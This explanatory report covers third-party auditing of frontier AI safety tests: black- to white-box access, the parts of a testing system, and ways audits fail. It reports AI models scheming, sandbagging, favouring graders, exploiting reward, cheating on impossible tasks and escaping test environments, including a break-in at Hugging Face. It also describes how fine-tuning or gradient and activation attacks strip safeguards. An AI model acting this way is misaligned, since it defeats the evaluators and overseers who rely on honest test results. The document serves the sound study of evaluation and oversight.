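# Third-party auditor access to AI safety testing: what external validation requires

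## What third-party auditors do and the words used for their access

A third-party auditor of artificial intelligence is an organisation, separate from an AI developer, that checks the developer's safety claims or practices. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer may claim, for example, that its newest model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or that its filters would keep such a person from getting that help. External validation means that an outsider confirms or refutes such a claim using evidence beyond the developer's word. Developers also bring in outsiders for expertise they lack, and "third-party assessment" covers both kinds of work.

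### Safety tests

Safety testers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They usually use a harness, which is software that gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and scores the result. Each run produces a transcript, a full record of inputs, outputs, reasoning, tool calls and score.

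Some tests measure dangerous capabilities. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets tools and a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and it passes if it breaks in and finds a hidden piece of text.

Other tests look for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 study of six frontier models. When testers strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal at odds with the developer's, several proved capable of "in-context scheming", or covertly working towards that goal. Because of the nudge, the result is stronger evidence of what the models could do than of what they usually do. In July 2026 Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, strategic deception and sabotage, and compared it with other recent OpenAI models. In a passage VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic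 described such tests as long simulated exchanges in high-stakes situations, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary testing with real users is less likely to catch.

A third group of tests probes safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. The tester acts as an attacker, for example by trying to wear down the model's refusals over many turns of conversation, or by making a request that names a chemical compound in an unusual notation. Both examples come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

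### Who does the testing and checking

Developers do most of this testing themselves. Under the large companies' published safety frameworks, an internal team tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and the team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal teams know their systems best, but they work for companies with release deadlines. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

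Outside evaluators test models under an agreement with the developer. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by itself. Apollo Research works on scheming, SecureBio on biology, Irregular on cybersecurity, and Transluce on tools for understanding how models behave. The developer decides whether to give evaluators access, and often pays them. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside evaluators, though some decline it.

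Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work. Brundage and colleagues credit their pre-release tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Government testers may also be able to use classified knowledge, which matters for weapons research, where developers may lack the data or expertise to write a good test. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the audits themselves, because they struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They would leave most audits to private organisations and have governments set the standards and supervise the auditors.

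A reviewer checking a company's compliance with its own safety framework reads the company's risk assessment and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the company has applied its own thresholds correctly. One example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A capability score alone could not have settled either point, since both depend on how Anthropic wrote its framework and what it knew at the time.

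A full audit would go further. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for establishing whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. In their "frontier AI audit", the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. By their account, no such practice existed at the end of 2025. Yet they also count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, so the boundary between a review and an audit is not sharp.

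METR came closer to the full version in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had extensive internal data and interviews with staff, but it looked only at how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Several organisations now want to do or promote such work, including the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage is based, and the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty.

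The distinction between testing and auditing has practical consequences. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. On a plain reading, a company could keep that promise by working with an evaluator and never opening its records to an auditor.

### Validation and extra capacity

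The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own tests. It may rerun some of them, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. It may review the method, for instance by asking whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. Or it may trace the developer's full reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for unstated assumptions and evidence the developer left out.

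To check robustness, the assessor tests the same safety claim with its own methods. It can design and run an open-ended evaluation, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. If different methods give the same answer, the claim is less likely to be a product of how the developer designed its tests.

Supplementation means outsiders add specialist knowledge or labor to the developer's internal assessment. A biosecurity specialist might help design a test, or a contractor might do some of the work during a busy period before a release.

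OpenAI described its own practice in similar terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), listing independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

Outside teams independently evaluated GPT-5, using their own methods to test areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safety mitigations.

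The methodology review concerned gpt-oss, a model whose weights (its learned numbers) OpenAI planned to publish for anyone to download. The worry was that a malicious user could fine-tune the model (train it further) until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI did this fine-tuning itself to estimate the worst case, then spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with outside reviewers. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI chose a review over a new test because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment.

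In expert probing, biology specialists tested their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and distinguishes it from red teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards.

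Supplementation does not amount to validation, and the Frontier Model Forum itself writes that it is "less about evaluating claims". Expert probing mostly falls into the same category. The specialists chose the scenarios and tested OpenAI's claim about how far a novice could get, but their scores went into an assessment that OpenAI designed and concluded. The exercise would have come much closer to an independent evaluation if the specialists had published their own verdict.

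An independent evaluation can validate a claim because the outside evaluator chooses the method, runs the test and draws the conclusion, but only if the test is relevant to the claim. OpenAI leaves this work open-ended, so an evaluator may soundly measure how long a model can work unaided but not test the company's claim that its biological safeguards hold.

Confirmation covers a wider range of work. An assessor who reruns a test produces new evidence about the result. One who reviews the methodology produces evidence about the test's design, but cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. An assessor who reviews the whole safety argument from documents learns how the safeguards should work, which may not match how they actually work. The assessor can show that the conclusion follows from the developer's evidence, but may still be relying on the developer for that evidence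 to be accurate and complete.

### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

What a third-party auditor can establish depends heavily on what it can access. The usual terms for this access come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

**Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. The auditor can try hundreds of differently worded requests to see whether any gets past the model's refusals.

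**Grey-box access** adds a limited ability to see or change the model's internals. A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a model refuses two versions of a harmful request. Both attempts look equally unsuccessful to a black-box tester. A tester who can see the token probabilities may notice that the second wording made a compliant answer more likely, and can build on that wording.

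**White-box access** gives an auditor full access to a model, including its weights, its activations (the values the network computes as it processes an input) and the ability to fine-tune it. The auditor can study the activations during a deceptive answer and try to trace the mechanism that produced it. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, but a developer can also offer fine-tuning through an interface that hides the weights, which is better described as grey-box access.

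**Outside-the-box access** is access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, internal test results and decision records. An auditor who has the training data can check whether it contains the test questions. If it does, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access. An auditor who holds every weight of a model still cannot inspect the data that went into it, and the reviewers of gpt-oss could criticise OpenAI's experiment without repeating it. Writers also define the terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the source code and training procedure as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues count them as outside-the-box access. An auditor's statement that it had "white-box access" therefore means little without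 a list of what it received. The terms also don't specify which version of the model the auditor tested. For measuring a dangerous capability, plain black-box access to a helpful-only model can be more useful than token probabilities from a public version that refuses to answer.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that it should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful, but they point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The guarantee looks even weaker now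 that models can sometimes recognise a test. NPR quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warning that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

### From pre-release trials to embedded assessments

In 2023 a few outside groups, including METR's predecessor ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release. As of January 2024 the voluntary outside audits known to Casper and colleagues still involved black-box access and limited documentation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Later that year some testers of GPT-5 could read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Most evaluators at the end of 2025, however, had the same access as the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report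 (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers who investigated got six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic then promised Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with some of its internal resources, Transluce's for six weeks and Apollo's for four months. Several safety researchers told NPR that the terms fell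 well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

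## Why a testing system built for internal use fails an outside check

A practical reason for the demand for employee-like access is that developers build their testing systems for employees. The people who run the tests can log in to the company's computers, ask a colleague what a file name means and rerun anything that looks odd. This doesn't make their results wrong, but an outsider may be unable to verify results that a colleague could check in an afternoon.

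Suppose a developer publicly reports that its new model solves 20 of 100 hazardous cyber tasks, below the company's threshold of 25. The company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 25, and it has released this one without them. An auditor wants to know whether the claim is true and whether it justifies the release.

### Seven parts of a testing system

Companies arrange their systems differently, but a result like this usually depends on seven parts: a checkpoint store, an inference server, a harness with its tools, a task set, a grader, logs and a report.

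Staff pick a model from the checkpoint store by an internal name, and they know from memory or old messages how it differs from the others. If somebody later saves a newer version under the same name, the team can tolerate the ambiguity. The auditor cannot tell from the name whether the score of 20 belongs to the version the company released, one from three weeks earlier, or one that refuses hacking requests. A refusal counts as a failed task, so the score of a model that refuses often will understate its ability. Without credentials for the store, the auditor has to trust the developer about which model was tested.

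The inference server is the set of computers that loads a checkpoint and produces its answers. Its settings determine how random the answers are, how long the model may reason and what hidden instructions it receives. The internal team has its own server and knows the defaults, while outsiders mostly connect through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. Brundage and colleagues list problems with API access: very low request limits, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, timeouts on the largest models, and providers that switch to a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. In this example, such errors all lower the score, as when a task fails because the connection dropped, and the developer hopes to report a low score. The auditor has to trust that the developer's server worked properly and that the model caused the 80 failures.

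The harness determines which tools the model gets, how long it can work and how many attempts it has. Performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A model that solves 20 tasks with one attempt at each might solve 30 with ten attempts. An internal harness may also depend on other company services, so an auditor cannot simply copy the code and run it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers cannot securely share some of this infrastructure. In those cases, the auditor relies on the developer's assurance that it made a serious effort to draw out the model's ability.

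The task set contains the hundred tasks and their solutions. The company keeps them private because hazardous tasks could help an attacker and leaked solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Its own staff can open any task and judge how hard it is. An auditor who cannot do this cannot interpret the threshold, since 25 out of 100 means little to someone who doesn't know what the tasks are. The Frontier Model Forum warns of tests so difficult that they fail to detect risks already within reach. The developer may also have started with 130 tasks and dropped 30 as faulty, perhaps for good reasons, and the auditor has to accept its account of which ones it dropped and why.

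The auditor cannot solve this by bringing other tasks, because the company chose 25 with its own tasks in mind and a score on different tasks is not comparable. The auditor also has material to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep held-out test sets private, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

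The grader decides whether a run counts as solved. For a capture-the-flag exercise, a short program can compare the model's answer with the hidden text. Other tasks, such as planning an attack, may need a person or a second language model to judge the answer against a marking guide. The staff who wrote the guide know how they treat a partial success, but may never have written it down. Five such decisions are enough to change a result from 20 solved runs to 25. Training can also teach a model to please the grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. An auditor who sees only the marks must trust both the guide and whoever applied it.

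Engineers keep logs, which contain the test transcripts, mainly to find faults, so they may overwrite a run when they repeat it, delete crashed runs, or save the final answer without the reasoning. The reasoning is especially important when a score is low, because the model may be sandbagging, meaning that it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI says that assessors may be able to detect this only by reading the chain of thought. The auditor also needs the result of every run. If the team ran a test three times and got 20, 24 and 27, but saved only one result, the auditor has to take the developer's word that there were no other runs.

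Complete logs can also be hard to check because of their volume. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported.

The last part is the report, which inside the company goes to managers who can question the testers before making a decision. The public version may keep the sentence about 20 tasks and leave out the doubts. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, often omit details of the method, and that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The sentence also doesn't say when the company set the threshold. The threshold of 25 was a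 commitment only if the company chose it before the test, rather than after seeing the result of 20, and the auditor has to take the company's word for that.

### Three ways the check can fail

These gaps cause three failures: an outside auditor cannot run the test, cannot tell what the developer ran, or cannot tell what the developer left out. A developer can fix one of these without fixing the others.

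To run the test, an outsider needs a checkpoint, a server, a working harness and the tasks. The reviewers of gpt-oss could not run OpenAI's experiment, but they could tell from its test records what it had run. By contrast, an evaluator with an ordinary API connection can run its own tests and form its own view of the model's hacking ability, but it learns nothing about how the developer arrived at its figure of 20.

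Omissions are the hardest to detect. Files can be accurate and consistent and still leave out the run that scored 27. To find that run, the auditor needs evidence the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and random samples of the logs, among other measures.

A developer can also leave out a whole kind of test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* addresses this problem in alignment testing. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Rerunning the existing evaluations could not answer that question, even if the results matched exactly.

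The resources OpenAI has offered its embedded assessors correspond fairly closely to the parts of a testing system. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with engineers. But each assessor gets only some of these, "based on what each evaluation needs". This partial access may be enough to run or understand a test, but it is less likely to be enough to find an omission, because nobody can say in advance which record would reveal it.

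### True findings that mislead

Even if the auditor has access to everything and confirms that the model solves exactly 20 tasks, people may still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part and treats it as enough to judge the whole. They describe four forms, including configuration drift, in which later changes to prompts, filters or tools make the audit out of date. The other three can mislead even if nothing changes.

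One mistake is to audit only the best-behaved system. A developer also has research models, previews for business partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the public model scores 20, an internal model might still score 40. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise from models in internal use, often long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor.

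Another mistake is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still help with it when the user splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. Academic researchers have spread such pieces across several accounts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the method later appeared in real use. A product that lets the model make many tool calls over several hours may also achieve what the model could not in a single exchange. In the invented example, the bare model might solve 20 tasks and the finished product 30. Testing the parts separately can also overstate the risk, since good controls can keep the risk from a very capable model low. To judge the risk, an auditor has to test the assembled system with its actual controls.

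The remaining error is to check the security of the product but not of the weights. A company may protect its public service with logins, request limits and monitoring but protect the computers that store the weights less well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and could also train it further on hacking, so that a score of 20 would no longer describe it. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft, and think there have probably been many more cases. An auditor who works only through the public interface would not see this weakness.

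Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis. That follows if the claim is that the company manages its risks well. The invented claim is much narrower, and an auditor could honestly confirm just that claim, provided the published verdict specified the model and test conditions and was limited to them.

### What outsiders have found

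Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe several cases in which outsiders found something a developer's own testing had missed, though most give little detail.

The government institutes' pre-release tests are the clearest examples of outside testers finding problems that any earlier internal testing had missed. The developers fixed these problems, so they presumably accepted them as real. Outsiders can't know whether the companies' own teams would have found them later.

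In the gpt-oss review, outside reviewers found what OpenAI calls "decision-relevant gaps" in its method. This is OpenAI's own account, but in it the company admits that a capable internal team had overlooked things that mattered. The gaps do not necessarily mean that OpenAI's original conclusion about the model was wrong.

More broadly, the Frontier Model Forum writes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often uncover subtle but important issues, such as mistakes in how the original team implemented a test or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. The Forum's members are the companies whose tests are being repeated, so they have little reason to exaggerate. But the Forum names no cases and gives no numbers, so it is unclear how often this happens.

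The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the most serious case, and the hardest to use as evidence. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment to get the solutions to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been a warning weeks earlier, when models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage. It patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

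That is strong evidence that an internal team can see a warning and underrate it, but it gives little support to ordinary outside testing. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, documented the incident only afterwards, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells the kind of embedded evaluation it recommends, but the timing supports its point. To catch the behaviour, an outsider would have needed to be there during training and able to see the infrastructure as well as the model.

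Developers also find and publish their own faults. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then entered outside organisations' systems. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 on gaps in current safety evaluations. The paper argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves over a longer conversation.

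These cases can't be turned into a rate, because outside tests that find nothing don't make the news. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its assessors publish, so some findings may never appear. The record supports the claim that outsiders sometimes catch important things that good internal teams miss, but not the stronger claim that internal results are usually wrong.

### The case for relying on internal testing

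The best argument for leaving the work to internal teams is that they know the system. They can test a model throughout its training and change the safety measures before anyone uses it, whereas an outsider may arrive two weeks before release. Even Apollo Research, whose business is outside evaluation, concedes that developers have more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an evaluator who works with several developers can collect those skills in one place. Apollo says this works only if such reviews become normal, not if one cooperative company allows them once.

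Aviation shows how both internal and external checks can fail. Brundage and colleagues recount how Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, on behalf of the American regulator. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Their knowledge of the aircraft did not protect them from that pressure. But the regulator lacked the expertise to understand the flawed flight-control system, and wrongly classed it as low-risk. Outsiders who do not understand a system are a poor check on the people who do. The insiders' knowledge is therefore a reason to keep internal testing and let auditors question the staff who do it, rather than a reason to exclude auditors.

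Duplication is a better objection. Repeating a large evaluation takes time and computing power, and a second team that makes the same assumptions may repeat the same mistake. For a model far below every threshold, a full rerun may well not be worth the effort. The selective reruns that the Frontier Model Forum describes are a sensible compromise, and a score of 20 against a limit of 25 is probably close enough to qualify for one. But an audit is meant to duplicate some work, because its value comes from a second result produced by people who had no release date to meet. Audits also put a developer that pays for them at an unfair disadvantage if its rivals do not. Brundage and colleagues see this as a reason to audit every frontier developer.

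Access also creates risk. Weights, training data and hazardous tasks are all worth stealing, and each additional person or computer with access to them makes theft more likely. An auditor who works for several companies might also reveal one company's secrets to another. Sometimes these risks justify refusing access. No developer should send its weights to an evaluator that cannot protect them, especially to check a claim that could be tested through an API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* likewise argues that auditors often do not need access to the entire learning pipeline. In most other cases, the risk affects where the auditor works and what it may take away. An auditor can read transcripts on the developer's premises, or run the hundred tasks on the developer's own machines, without taking any copies.

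## Access to the model: querying, removing safeguards, fine-tuning and reading internals

The tests an auditor can run through an API depend on what the developer has built into it. Customers can only send and receive text, but an auditor could also be allowed to see the model's private reasoning, switch off the filters, fine-tune a copy of the model on their own data, or read the values inside the network, all while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version of this access "de facto white-box" because the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

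### Querying, and what a failed attempt shows

Even plain querying requires an automated connection for the auditor, and the developer must keep the same model version running until the work ends. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that ordinary rate limits can stop an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

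The developer should also say which model is answering. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access their work required. They describe an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, and learned after publication that this was false. They found that querying alone was enough for many evaluations at the time, since most of these only measured behaviour, but they doubted that it would be enough for future models.

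If a model breaks into a test system, the auditor knows that it can, but a failure is much less informative. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused or sandbagged. The auditor may also have written a poor prompt or supplied the wrong tools. Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when an evaluation misses a dangerous capability.

An auditor can miss harmful behavior by chance. If a model would help with a certain harmful request once in every thousand attempts, an auditor who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no help at all. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts. That limit applies only to the prompts and settings the auditor used, and a cleverer prompt might succeed every time.

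### Reasoning text, token probabilities and checkpoints

Access to the raw chain of thought helps an auditor sort failures by cause. Take again the developer whose model solves 20 of 100 hazardous cyber tasks, against a threshold of 25. An auditor who sees only the final answers will find the 80 failures much alike. In the reasoning, the auditor may see that the model got stuck on 60 tasks, judged 15 improper, and found the right approach on five but dropped it without explanation. The developer only has to pass on text that the model already produces. The auditor still cannot see reasoning that the model does not write down.

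Token probabilities make measurements more precise. An auditor who wants to know how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question can read the probability once instead of asking the question a thousand times. Charnock and colleagues suggest that needing fewer queries can partly make up for a short evaluation. Token probabilities help less with a hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target computer responds. Developers have a reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

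To provide access to checkpoints, the developer has to load several versions of the model and label them correctly. The auditor can then compare the model before and after safety training, or look for the point at which a behaviour appeared. If an earlier checkpoint solved 35 of the cyber tasks and the released one solves 20, the auditor cannot tell from the scores alone whether training removed some of the skill or the model learned not to show it. Bucknall and Trager also recommend access to "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning, so that a researcher can tell what caused a difference in behaviour.

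### Switching off safeguards

A product may block a harmful request because the model refuses or because a separate filter stops the request or the reply. An auditor who sees only the final message often cannot tell which happened, and so cannot tell whether the product has two working defences or one.

To separate the model's behavior from the filters' effects, the developer can let the auditor turn the filters on and off, and preferably also show how the filters classified each message. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, and details such as classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

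The model's own refusals come from training and can't be switched off in the same way, so the developer must supply a helpful-only version. If that version solves 31 of the 100 tasks, the published score of 20 reflected the model's willingness as well as its skill, and the model is over the threshold. Charnock and colleagues count both kinds of access as black-box because the auditor still sees only outputs.

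A helpful-only model may still underperform. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who trains a model only against open refusals might accidentally teach it to do badly without saying so.

### Fine-tuning

With fine-tuning access, the auditor uploads examples, the developer's system trains a copy of the model on them, and the auditor queries the copy. OpenAI offered customers a remote service of this kind for GPT-3.5, but an auditor also needs to be able to use harmful examples and to know how the training works. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that commercial services left out the algorithmic details.

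Fine-tuning is worth the trouble because safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undid a language model's safeguards almost entirely by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a better estimate of what the model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. This matters most when other people will also be able to fine-tune the model, whether through published or stolen weights or a fine-tuning service.

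The result can be hard to interpret because fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as reveal existing ones. A model that improves after a single example probably had the skill already, but if it takes ten thousand worked solutions, the auditor may have created the dangerous capability the test was meant to measure. A fine-tuned model may also still fail only because the auditor chose poor examples.

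### Activations, gradients and weights

Gradients measure how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. An auditor can use them to calculate an attack instead of guessing one. Casper and colleagues note that such attacks often look like gibberish, so a person writing prompts would rarely find them. An auditor without access to a model's gradients can calculate attacks on an openly available model instead. These sometimes work on closed models, as they did on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

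Activations let an auditor examine what a model represents internally. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier used to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. By querying, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model does or doesn't pander. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to users' politics, although the classifiers might also have been too weak.

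An auditor can also change the model's activations and observe the effect. This is called steering when the aim is to push the model towards some trait, such as honesty, and a latent-space attack when the aim is to make it misbehave.

All this requires the developer to run the auditor's code alongside the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal to give auditors full access to a mock model, so they can develop their code on it before the developer runs that code on the real one. Casper and colleagues also say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Even an auditor who has the weights cannot tell from them what the model will do, because nobody has a method for translating billions of numbers into a full account of its behaviour.

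### The levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three Access Levels, which describe what an auditor receives. The AI Assurance Levels (AAL) of Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Access to the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
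| AL2, grey-box | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the auditor's data, token probabilities, the filters' responses and control over how the model picks each token | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | AL2 plus activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct access to the filters | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

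Each level also comes with a certain amount of information about the model, and with at least 20 working days.

AL1 requires more than its label suggests. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had public-level access, which fell short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, which have offered most of its parts at one time or another. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

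The scale's general taxonomy lists observing activations as grey-box access, but AL2 leaves it out. None of the levels mentions writing the first words of the model's answer or editing its reasoning, though both are useful in experiments.

### Experiments that vary the access

Nobody can count the false negatives in an audit of a commercial model, because nobody knows which flaws the auditors missed. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team, which isn't told what the flaw is, tries to find it.

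In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, had four teams with differing access look for a hidden objective in a model that they had trained to exploit its reward system. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods for reading the model's internals could recover the objective, but simply asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. This shows that a well-equipped team can succeed, but with four teams and one model, the number of successes is weak evidence of how much any particular form of access contributes.

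Taylor and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, made the game harder by having their red team prepare three models that did not sandbag alongside two that did. One of the sandbaggers, Cedar, was a large model that imitated a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password. Without the password, it answered eight, after a muddled count like one a weak model might produce. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

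A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours in the first phase to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They had the weights and could read transcripts, try prompts and apply deception probes, but they could not train the models. They classified one model correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and declared Cedar, which was sandbagging, the only one fit for deployment. In the second phase they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. After they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores jumped, and they raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the models they had wrongly suspected. But they stopped suspecting Oak, which was sandbagging, and finished with two of the five correct.

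Two out of five is a poor score, and the extra time may account for part of the improvement. Fine-tuning worked better than that score indicates. Training on one correct example from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models whenever anyone tried it. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks, where it would probably have exposed Oak. Training a model not to refuse, or training it on a different kind of task, did not work. Fine-tuning also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in a model's test score did not prove sandbagging.

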